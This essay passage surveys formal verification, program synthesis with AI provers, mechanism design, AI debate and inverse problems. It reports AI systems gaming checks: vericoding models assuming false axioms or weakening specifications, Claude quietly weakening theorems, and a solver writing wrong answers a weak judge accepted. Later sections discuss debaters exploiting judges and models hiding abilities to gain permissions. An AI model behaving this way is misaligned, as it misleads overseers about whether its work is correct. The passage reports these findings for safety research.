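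- The proposer now needs 10a + b to lie between 21 and 23 while b lies between 1 and 3. That puts 10a between 18 and 22, so a must be 2. The proposer tries a = 2 and b = 1.
- The checker subtracts 2x from every part of the requirement and gets 1 ≤ 1 ≤ 3, which is true whatever x is. It accepts the program.

Two of the eleven inputs, 0 and 10, were enough to find a correct pair of numbers. The first guess also fails at *x* = 1, so the checker could have returned that counterexample instead, but it would have left more candidates. Nine pairs satisfy the requirement at both 0 and 1, while only three satisfy it at both 0 and 10, and all three are correct. The method can also show that a specification is unrealizable. If the task also required *a* to be odd, no candidate would satisfy it at both 0 and 10, so none could satisfy the whole specification.

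The checker solves a verification problem in each round, so synthesis by this method usually requires solving many of them. The correctness of the result depends on the checker. A checker that tried only x = 0 and x = 1 would wrongly accept a = 4 and b = 1, which gives 41 at x = 10.

### When examples are the whole specification

The inequality above determines the correct outputs for every input, and the examples only help the search. A full specification of sorting also does this, by requiring that the output be in order and contain exactly the items of the input. Someone who forgets the second requirement may get a program that always returns an empty list.

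Most spreadsheet users will not write a formal specification. In 2011 Sumit Gulwani, a researcher at Microsoft, published a method that needs only examples, and Microsoft built it into Excel 2013 as FlashFill. The user types the desired result for a row or two, and FlashFill finds a small program that produces those results and runs it on the other rows.

Suppose a column contains full names and the user types "Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace". One program that fits takes the last word. Others take everything after the first space, take the last eight characters, or always write "Lovelace". On "Grace Brewster Hopper" these four programs return "Hopper", "Brewster Hopper", "r Hopper" and "Lovelace". All four fit the user's example equally well, so the tool has to guess which one the user meant.

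Gulwani's method stores all the programs that fit the user's examples in a compact form, since there may be far too many to list. It ranks simple programs higher, and ranks programs that copy text from the input above ones that write fixed text. It can also highlight rows on which the programs disagree, so the user knows which rows to check. If the user gives a second example, the method removes every program that gets it wrong.

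A designer normally benefits from having many possible solutions. FlashFill's designer is closer to the person with the unlabelled thermostat, because the user wants a particular result for each row and the examples given so far do not identify it. The tool is still useful, mainly because users can recognize a wrong result, such as an incorrect surname.

### The cost of proof, and where the bugs were

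Until recently, proving that a large program met its full specification took years. Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed one of the best-known proofs in 2009, for seL4, a small *kernel*, the part of an operating system that controls the rest. They proved that its C code meets its specification on every input, assuming that the compiler and the hardware work correctly. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that verifying the 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of code.

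Klein and colleagues designed and wrote the kernel itself in about two person-years, roughly a tenth of the time it took to prove it correct. For computers, by contrast, designing a system is harder than checking it in the worst case. People could rely on their understanding while building the kernel, but they had to spell out every step of the proof for the proof checker. About nine of the 20 person-years spent on the proof went into one-off work on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

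The other famous example is CompCert, a compiler that translates C into machine code. Its main theorem is that the machine code behaves as the C program specifies. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a compiler researcher, reports that the first version took about three person-years and 42,000 lines. The proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

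In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested what this work had achieved by generating random C programs, running them through many compilers and comparing the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tried sometimes produced wrong code without a warning. CompCert's mistakes were in parts that the proof did not cover. After its developers fixed these, six years of processor time spent on testing found no more wrong code.

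One of CompCert's problems came from its model of the processor, which is part of E in the notation used here. The compiler sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits reserved for it. The proof allowed this because the model omitted the limit, but the next program in the chain rejected the instruction.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects each system to the network and disk, where real conditions violated the proofs' assumptions. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols.

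Both studies give good reason to trust machine-checked proofs about what they cover. They also suggest looking for bugs in a verified system where the specification ends or relies on assumptions about the system's surroundings.

### Programs that arrive with their proofs

Program synthesis used to work only for short programs in restricted languages. Large language models removed that restriction because they can write ordinary code, and a proof checker can reject their mistakes. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines *vericoding* as a task in which an AI model receives a formal specification and must return a program and a proof that the program meets it. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, most of which need fewer than 100 lines of code.

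One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of zeros and ones. The specification requires the result to be another such list whose value is the sum of the two input values. It does not specify how to carry digits. The model writes a program and a proof, and the checker either accepts them or returns error messages that the model can use in its next try. For most tasks the models had five tries. The process is similar to the search for a and b above, but the feedback is often a step the checker could not confirm instead of an input that fails.

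The nine models in the study did best in Dafny, a language whose checker finds many proof steps by itself, and worst in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the proof.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.2% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

AI systems have improved a great deal since then. By October 2026, the AI agent in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) had solved all 100 tasks in part of another benchmark for about $111. The count falls to 96 if proofs that use forbidden axioms are excluded.

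Bursuc and colleagues also had to screen for answers in which the models got around the task by assuming something false, from which anything follows, or by replacing the requirement with one that is always true. They withheld the ordinary tests that came with some tasks, because a model that sees the tests can easily write a program just to pass them.

Even solutions that passed the checker without cheating sometimes proved something other than what the task was meant to require. Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poorly translated from another language, so the problem affected roughly a quarter of the sample.

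### Proofs about 123 existing libraries

Most software in use today was written without a proof, and replacing it all would take a long time. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a way to prove properties of existing code. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had its AI model Claude prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

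The specifications came from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests libraries by *fuzzing*, which means feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any cause a failure. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library. Claude's proofs cover 239 of these entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, on every input below 64 megabytes, whereas fuzzing can try only some of those inputs.

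Here S is the library's compiled code, E is a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and φ is exiting normally. The code existed before the project began, so this is checking rather than synthesis, and what Claude wrote was the proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proof's total length at about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. No person will read all of this or needs to, because a small proof checker verifies it.

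Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was an overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, in which certain inputs make the program write past the end of its memory. Proof attempts are good at finding such errors because they fail at the exact step where the code can go wrong, even if the input that triggers the error is rare.

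OpenNET reports that the guarantee does not cover problems caused by concurrent threads, libraries loaded at startup, or faulty hardware. The guarantee also applies to code compiled for RISC-V, while most laptops and servers use x86 processors. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents a machine-checked proof for a complete x86 program on Linux and explains that x86 is harder to model.

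More importantly, exiting normally is a weak requirement. A library for reading images can meet it and still return the wrong image, and a library whose functions did nothing would pass many of the same tests. This hardly matters when checking existing libraries, because people already use them and know roughly what they do, so learning that they cannot crash only adds to that knowledge. But a designer who gave an AI model the same specification might well get the library that does nothing. Partial specifications are therefore much more useful for checking existing systems than for producing new ones.

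Some software has a fuller specification. The compression format zlib has a published standard, and it allows a direct comparison of synthesis and checking. *who watches the watchers* recounts how ten AI agents synthesized a new zlib program together with its proof. Claude checked the zlib code already in the Linux kernel, proving that it follows the standard. The new program protects only people who switch to it, while the proof about the kernel applies to code already running on a great many machines.

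Google has proved stronger properties of existing code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about the unmodified machine code of the library behind the messaging app Signal. One of the proved properties is that an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. AI agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines state the security properties and describe how the processor behaves. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications but not the agents that wrote the proofs.

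### The specification bottleneck

Like Dickson, Kleppmann predicted that once proofs became easy to produce, specifications would be the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that this has happened. They point out that a proof checker does not settle whether the mathematical model matches the real program or whether the specification describes what people want.

In one test, researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude returned what was essentially the textbook version of the method Etcd uses. It passed every formal check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's actual code. Such descriptions from leading AI models scored near 100% on grammar but only about 46% on agreement with the code. A proof about a description like this may be valid and still not apply to the program. Proofs about machine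 code largely avoid the problem, because they need a model of the processor but not of each program.

Tolmach and Klaus illustrate the second question with school algebra. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45. Researchers gave an AI system the false claim that the answer is 51 and asked it to write the claim in Lean. The system declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so any conclusion follows from that condition, including that the answer is 51. In another study they cite, an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original.

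People who work with these tools report similar problems. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes how Claude wrote a 7,800-line compiler proof in four days, comparable to one that had taken the writer several months by hand. It also warns that models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how an expert had Claude, in 2025, formalize an old research paper. More than 60% of the resulting code consisted of definitions, whose correctness Lean cannot check, and someone would have had to audit the whole work to be certain of them. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the company Succinct reports that the trusted definitions were harder to write than the proofs.

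Several of these accounts come from companies that sell verification and benefit from the idea that specifications need experts. But Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in the same places in 2017, when people still wrote the proofs. The difficulty is old, though it used to get less attention than the work of writing proofs.

Kleppmann thinks that writing a specification is vastly easier than writing a proof by hand, and the Signal work supports this, with 250 lines of proof for every line that people have to trust. Sometimes most of the specification already exists. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how engineers turn published cryptographic standards into formal specifications and then prove that the code follows them. Standards for encryption methods specify the exact output for each input, but few other programs have anything like this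 to start from.

Engineers can also test a specification. As part of Anthropic's project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it matches a formal account of the language. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, according to OpenNET, and the differences were known edge cases. This kind of testing needs a trusted system to compare with, which a program that does something new doesn't have, so somebody has to read its specification and consider what it leaves out.

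Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, accepts that AI has brought formal verification into the mainstream but is wary of programs labeled "formally verified", because people use the label to mean many different things. It may mean that a program never crashes, that it follows a standard, or that somebody proved a theorem about a simplified version of it. A buyer needs to see the theorem and its assumptions to know which meaning applies.

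### Checking without a full specification

No one has a full specification of an aligned AI system, so the methods that worked for seL4 and Signal do not apply to such a system as a whole, but they do apply to the ordinary software around it. For example, a developer might prove that an AI agent's container gives it no access to files outside one folder, though this would not show that the agent's work inside the folder is honest.

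Developers can also write partial specifications of a model's own behaviour, such as a rule that it must never reveal a password stored in its instructions. The results for the 123 libraries suggest using these specifications mainly as checks. If developers train a model on a partial rule, they are using the rule to specify a new system, which may satisfy it in a useless or harmful way. They can still learn something about the system they have from a rule they keep out of training. Bursuc and colleagues withheld their tests from the models for much the same reason. The check loses this value if developers keep retraining until the model passes it.

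AI may also help with rules that nobody has written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs in which a program breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. These rarely cause the crashes that automated tools look for. Of four ways of using language models to find them, the simplest worked best. A model that can infer what a program is for may also be able to notice when another AI system departs from what its users obviously wanted. But its verdict is a judgement, not a proof, and such judgements can be wrong even in software. In a study cited by Tolmach and Klaus, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that AI had written.

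Alignment work already uses something like the proposer-checker loop. Testers act as the checker by looking for requests that make a model behave badly, and developers train the model on what the testers find. But testers try only some inputs, so they can miss counterexamples. The training examples are also consistent with many possible behaviours, so they don't determine which one the model has learned, just as a user's examples in FlashFill can fit many programs.

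FlashFill's users can see that "r Hopper" is not a surname, but someone overseeing an AI system that designs drugs or writes a million lines of code may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. Correcting such a system by example rewards whatever looks right to the overseer, including mistakes the overseer cannot see.

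## Mechanism design and AI debate

An overseer who cannot see the mistakes in an AI system's work could reward a second system for pointing them out. This helps only if the second system gets more reward for reporting real mistakes than for inventing them. Choosing rules that make this true is a problem in *mechanism design*, a branch of economics that dates from the 1960s.

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants do into an outcome, as in an auction or an election. Each participant has private information, such as what a painting is worth to them, and pursues their own aims. The designer looks for rules under which the outcome meets a goal in *equilibrium*, when nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. The rules are S, the participants are E and the goal is φ. Mechanism design is the synthesis counterpart of the analysis that game theorists usually do, which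 takes the rules as given and predicts how people will play.

### Why an honest bid is the best bid

Suppose a painting is worth 10 to Ann, 7 to Ben and 4 to Cara. The auctioneer wants it to go to whoever values it most, but doesn't know these numbers. If the winner pays their own bid, Ann will try to guess Ben's bid and offer slightly more. If she guesses too low, Ben gets the painting.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth 10 to Ann, 7 to Ben and 4 to Cara. If all three bid honestly, Ann wins, pays 7 and gains 3. Any other bid above 7 would give her the same result, and a bid below 7 would lose her the painting. Ben could win only by bidding more than 10, and he would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to him. If Cara did the same, she would lose 6. Neither Ben nor Cara would gain by bidding less, since both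 already lose the auction.

Bidding one's true value is best whatever the others bid. Let v be a bidder's value and m the highest rival bid. The winner pays m, so winning is worth v − m. A bid of v wins whenever v is greater than m, which is exactly when winning is profitable, so no other bid can do better. Economists call such a strategy *dominant*, and a bidder who has one does not need to know anything about the rivals.

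The proof assumes that bidders act separately. If Ann pays Ben to stay away, she gets the painting for 4. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), explaining that year's Nobel prize in economics, gives an example with two licences. One firm values the pair at 2 and either licence alone at nothing. A rival values the pair at 1 and each licence at 0.5. The usual extension of the second-price auction charges each winner the amount by which their presence reduces the other bidders' total value, so with honest bids the first firm gets both licences and pays 1. But the rival can bid 2 for one licence in its own name and 2 for the other under a false name. It then wins both and pays nothing, because the auction treats the two names as separate bidders and, judging by the bids, neither name's presence reduces the total value the others receive.

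### What no rules can achieve

A designer cannot try every conceivable set of rules. The *revelation principle* makes this unnecessary, because a mechanism in which people only report their private information can achieve any outcome that any other mechanism achieves in equilibrium.

The proof starts with any mechanism that has an equilibrium, in which a participant with private information t plays s(t). In a second mechanism, participants report their information to a clerk, who plays s(report) for them in the first. If someone with information t could gain by reporting t′ instead, they could also have gained in the first mechanism by playing s(t′) instead of s(t), so s would not be an equilibrium. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the second mechanism, and it leads to the same outcome.

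For example, if two bidders' values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 and the winner pays their own bid, each bidder does best by bidding half their value. In the honest version, bidders report their values and the winner pays half of what they reported.

To prove that a goal is out of reach, it is now enough to show that no mechanism with honest reports achieves it. Two famous theorems of this kind show that certain specifications are unrealizable:

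- The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, is about voting. Suppose at least three options can win, voters may rank them in any order, and the rule leaves nothing to chance. If honest voting is a dominant strategy for everyone, the rule must make one voter a dictator.
- The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem of 1983 is about a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item. If the ranges of possible values overlap, no rules can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the item more, while also keeping participation voluntary and using no outside money.

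The first theorem does not apply to the second-price auction because bidders' aims are restricted. Each cares only about whether they win and what they pay. The auction also suggests why the second theorem holds. To make both the buyer and the seller honest in the same way, the rules would charge the buyer the seller's value and pay the seller the buyer's value. If the seller values the item at 3 and the buyer values it at 8, the buyer pays 3, the seller receives 8, and somebody else has to supply the missing 5. The theorem shows that no scheme can complete every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. If both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the best unsubsidized rules allow a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 2.5, and they capture about 84% of the possible gains.

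Governments that give away valuable rights therefore cannot rely on resale to correct a bad initial allocation. From 1982 the United States assigned mobile phone licences by lottery. *Putting Auction Theory to Work* (Milgrom, 2004) describes how speculators won many of them and how the resulting fragmented ownership delayed nationwide service.

### Selling the radio spectrum

New Zealand was the first country to try the theory on a large scale. In 1990, on the advice of consultants, it sold rights to radio frequencies in sealed second-price auctions, with a separate auction for each licence. One firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. Milgrom quotes these figures from the economist John McMillan, and adds that the sales raised NZ$36 million, although the consultants had predicted NZ$250 million. The government's results, in Radio Spectrum Management's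 *Radio Frequency Tender 2*, show a nationwide mobile phone right selling for NZ$5,000, while two similar rights in the same sale raised nearly all of the NZ$36 million.

The low revenue may reflect a poor forecast more than a poor auction. Crandall (1998), in *New Zealand Spectrum Policy*, found that New Zealand's prices for mobile phone rights were very similar to American prices after adjusting for demographic differences. Milgrom identifies a more serious fault. Several television licences were nearly identical, and a firm that wanted one had to guess which auction to enter. One bidder offered NZ$401,000 for each of six licences and got one for NZ$100,000, while another firm paid NZ$401,000 each for four. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy when there is one item for sale, or when the value of each item doesn't depend on the others, but the consultants applied the rule where neither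 condition held.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) faced the same difficulty in 1994. Auction theory helped it decide questions such as whether to sell the licences together or one after another, according to *Selling Spectrum Rights* (McMillan, 1994). Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee proposed selling all of them at once in many rounds, with bidding open on every licence until nobody wanted to raise any bid. Firms could then see the prices and switch between similar licences. An activity rule stopped them from waiting, since a firm bidding on ten licences early could not bid on eleven later. The 1994 auctions raised about $20 billion, twice the forecast, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences.

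The rules still needed years of repair, as Roth (2002) describes in *The Economist as Engineer*. The FCC learned some of the repairs from other countries' mistakes. In an Australian sale of television licences, a newcomer submitted the highest bid, the next highest, and several more below that, then withdrew them one by one until it won the licences at a far lower price. The FCC therefore made bidders pay a deposit and cover any loss if they withdrew. Firms also threatened each other by using the last three digits of their bids to name licences, which the FCC had not foreseen. From 1997 it accepted only preset bid amounts. In one auction, generous payment plans led all the major bidders to default.

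The most ambitious design was the incentive auction of 2016–17, in which the FCC bought frequencies from television stations and sold them to wireless companies. The FCC paid $10.1 billion for 14 channels and sold most of the freed spectrum for $19.8 billion. Assigning the stations that stayed on air to new channels that did not interfere with each other meant satisfying more than a million constraints. The surplus is consistent with the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, under which rules without a subsidy will miss some worthwhile trades but can still produce profitable ones.

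### Matching doctors to hospitals

American medical graduates get their first jobs through a clearinghouse. Graduates and hospitals rank each other, and an algorithm assigns the places. The goal is a *stable* matching, in which no doctor and hospital both prefer each other to their assigned matches. A pair that did would have a reason to make their own arrangement outside the clearinghouse.

In 1962, David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a method that can be used to match doctors to hospitals. Each doctor applies to their first choice. Each hospital provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice, until the applications stop. The result is stable because any hospital a doctor would prefer has already rejected that doctor in favour of people it ranked higher. Ranking hospitals honestly is a dominant strategy for the doctors. Roth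 proved that no method that always gives a stable result can make honest ranking dominant for the hospitals as well.

Stability matters in practice. Of eight British regional schemes that Roth studied, both stable ones survived, while four of the six unstable ones failed. To rule out other explanations, John Kagel and Roth had groups of 12 people act out the market in a laboratory. Players gradually stopped making costly early deals under a stable algorithm, but not under the algorithm that had failed in Newcastle.

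When Roth took charge of redesigning the American match in 1995, the theory did not cover it, because about 1,000 of the more than 20,000 applicants belonged to couples who wanted jobs near each other. With couples, a stable matching may not exist, and the theory's other guarantees no longer hold. Roth and Elliott Peranson wrote an algorithm that repairs instabilities one at a time and tested it on the lists from earlier years. It found a stable matching every time. Letting applicants propose instead of hospitals changed the result for only about 20 people a year, and only about one applicant in a thousand could have gained from a dishonest list. The experiments thus showed that the theorems, though false for this market, were nearly true. Roth compares the work to building bridges, which takes more than the physics of rigid beams. The clearinghouse adopted the design for 1998.

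### Debate as a mechanism

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a mechanism whose participants are AI systems. Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The specification is that honest answers win in equilibrium, and the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

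For example, suppose one debater states a false total for a column of a million numbers and must then give totals for the two halves. Either the two totals don't add up to the first, or at least one of them is wrong and the opponent points to that half. After twenty such rounds a single number remains, and the judge checks it against the column.

The general argument comes from complexity theory. With one adviser, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle questions whose answers have short proofs. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls this a promising analogy, but it is only an analogy for human judges, who make mistakes. Unlike an auctioneer, who can hardly be wrong about which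 bid is highest, a judge can be wrong about which argument is better, and the debaters benefit from any error they can cause.

### Arguments that nobody can refute

The 2018 argument also relied on debaters with unrealistic computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a feasible amount of computation. However, these protocols require debaters to write out a complete argument instead of examining only the disputed part.

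Debates that do zoom in have another weakness, the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone to answer. For example, a computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number isn't prime, even when it can't find the number's factors. A debater who falsely says that such a number is prime can divide the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which, and so loses.

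*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, only gives each part a probability. The prover must then choose a part, say whether its probability is too high or too low, and defend that judgment. In the example, the estimator can give every range some probability of containing a factor without locating the factor. If the prover can't locate it either, the prover can't show that any particular probability is wrong, so the false claim fails.

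The protocol also rejects some true claims. If an argument needs all of its thousand steps, a slight doubt about each step becomes a serious doubt about the conclusion. The guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore covers only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions still hold after small changes in the probabilities of their steps. The guarantee against dishonest provers does not need this condition. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of its authors later found and fixed the error.

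This guarantee is also weaker than the one for the second-price auction. Every dishonest prover loses to some estimator, but which estimator wins may depend on the prover's strategy. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol in which following the rules honestly is a dominant strategy for both sides on every question. Debaters then don't need to anticipate each other, which should also make them easier to train.

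### Experiments with human and AI judges

These theorems assume a judge who answers simple questions correctly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people on little-known scientific and technical subjects. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three short turns each. Roughly half of the judges started with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing a single adviser, who argued for either the right or the wrong answer, did not help (51.3% before, 48.8% after). When groups of judges cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

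These gains are real, but an individual judge was still only slightly more accurate than chance. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the increase in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be random variation.

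Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their tests on programming and logic puzzles, one model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarizing them. Further rounds of rebuttal did not help. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible, and developers could test for both conditions in advance.

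*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) trained its debaters on the game, which neither of the previous two studies did. A Gemini model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged the solutions without ever seeing the correct answers. With no critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also trained as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when trained on the correct answers, and it held up as training went on. That stability matters more than the two-point gain over training without a critic, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

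The result depended on a repair of the kind Roth describes. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. They believe debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

Human judges have weaknesses too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests them on debates in which one side deliberately uses rhetorical tricks. It includes only debates in which the tricks had already swayed an AI judge, so it can show that such tricks work but not how often debaters would find them.

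### Where a debater's aims come from

Mechanism design takes the participants' aims as given. For example, a phone company wants profit both before and after an auction. An AI debater's aims, if it has any, come from its training, and the debate is part of that training. The theorems show what debaters will do if they want to win, but not that training will make them want to.

Supporters of debate can reply that the aims don't matter. Training strengthens whatever behaviour wins, so if honesty wins in equilibrium and training approaches equilibrium, the debaters will end up behaving honestly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) relies on this reasoning. It requires that both debaters be honest in equilibrium, even with realistic computing power, so that training can reach that equilibrium. Irving and colleagues had already noted that this could fail if debaters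 learn honesty, forget how to answer lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to the next debater that lies.

The work of Kenton and colleagues partly supports the reply. When they instructed the model to behave in a misaligned way, training overrode the instruction and accuracy still rose. But an instruction is probably easier to override than an aim the model acquired over a long training run. The critic's long objections also support the reply, because writing at length was the best response to a judge who favoured length, and training produced it. Training does seem to move toward winning play, but in the game as built, with all the judge's faults, rather than in the game the theorems describe.

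A harder problem is that debate's incentives may end with training, whereas an auction's are present at every sale. Irving and colleagues suggest that a trained system can answer directly, without a debate, and then nothing rewards honesty. A model that values honesty and one that has learned to please its grader may give the same answers in training and different ones later. Buhl and colleagues would therefore continue training while the system is in use, and use it only where occasional errors are tolerable.

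Another approach is to design on the assumption that the AI system's aims are unknown. (In assistance games, the machine is instead unsure of the person's aims.) *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) describes an AI system by its preferences, possible actions and information, all hidden from the designer. These preferences can be just a summary of consistent behaviour. The paper assumes that a system can hide an ability but cannot fake one, and proves a version of the revelation principle for this case.

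In one application, a developer tests a model and then decides what to let it do. If more capable models tend to have better aims, the developer can do as well as someone who knew everything about the model, because a weak model with bad aims cannot pass the tests that earn wider permissions. If more capable models tend to have worse aims, testing is useless because the models that most need restricting can pretend to be weak, and the developer can do no better than to give every model the same permissions. Which case holds depends on how training shapes aims, so the developer has to study the models to find out.

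## Inverse problems, reward learning and assistance games

Inferring a system's goals from its behaviour is an inverse problem, because it means working backward from effects to their cause. A *forward map* F takes causes to the effects they produce. In an *inverse problem*, we are given the effects d and look for a cause c such that F(c) = d. A hospital scanner solves one when it turns X-ray readings into a picture of the inside of a body. Some alignment researchers work on the inverse problem of inferring what people want from what they do, so that a machine can help them get it.

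### When a tiny error changes the answer

In 1902 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard set three conditions for a well-posed problem. A solution must exist, there must be only one, and it must change only a little when the data change a little. The problem of identifying the unlabelled box on the wall fails the second condition, because the box could be a thermostat or a timer. A problem can fail the third condition even when it meets the first two.

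Suppose two instruments measure combinations of two unknown quantities, giving x + y = 2 and x + 1.001y = 2.001. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.001y = 0.001, so y = 1 and x = 1. If the second reading were 2.002 instead, a change of about one part in two thousand, y would be 2 and x would be 0. The solution is this sensitive because the instruments measure almost the same thing. It depends on the small difference between their readings, and a small error can be larger than that difference.

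The usual remedy is *regularization*, which adds an assumption about which solutions are plausible. In the version named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, the solver picks the c that minimizes

‖F(c) − d‖² + λ‖c‖².

The first term penalizes a poor fit to the data, the second penalizes large solutions, and λ sets the balance between them. With λ = 0.01, the formula gives about (0.997, 0.998) whether the second instrument reads 2.001 or 2.002.

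The added assumption is that the unknown quantities are probably small. If this assumption is false, the answer will be stable but incorrect. For example, when the true values are 0 and 2, perfect instruments read 2 and 2.002, and the formula still returns roughly (1, 1).

### Imaging bodies and rock

A computed tomography (CT) scanner sends X-rays through the body from many directions. Each reading amounts to the sum of the tissue's absorption along one line. If a slice of the body is divided into four squares, and each row and each column adds up to 5, the top left and bottom right squares could each be 5 and the others 0, or the reverse, or all four could be 2.5. One more reading along a diagonal would determine all four values.

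Johann Radon proved in 1917 that the sums along all lines through a picture determine the picture. The scanner that Godfrey Hounsfield's team first used on a patient in 1971 took 28,800 readings to fill in 6,400 squares. Noise damages the finest detail most, so the software smooths the picture, which is a form of regularization. Technicians test the process by scanning a *phantom*, an object whose contents they know. They also know that a metal hip produces streaks across the image, because it absorbs X-rays in a way that simple versions of the forward map leave out.

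In seismic imaging, survey crews send a pulse of sound into the ground and time the echoes. An echo that returns after two seconds could come from rock 2 km down if sound travels at 2 km per second, or from 3 km down if it travels at 3 km per second. A second receiver 3 km away can distinguish the two cases, because the echo reaches it after 2.5 seconds in the first and about 2.24 seconds in the second. Geophysicists know the equations for sound but not how its speed varies from place to place, so their images are less certain than a CT scan. They can test an image by drilling a well, and drillers sometimes find nothing.

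Both methods work because physicists established the forward map separately, in experiments where they knew the cause. When the data fit two answers, the operators can often choose a new measurement that distinguishes them. They can also check their added assumptions against a phantom or a well. An inverse problem without these advantages may have the same mathematical form and be much harder to solve reliably.

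### Inferring goals from behaviour

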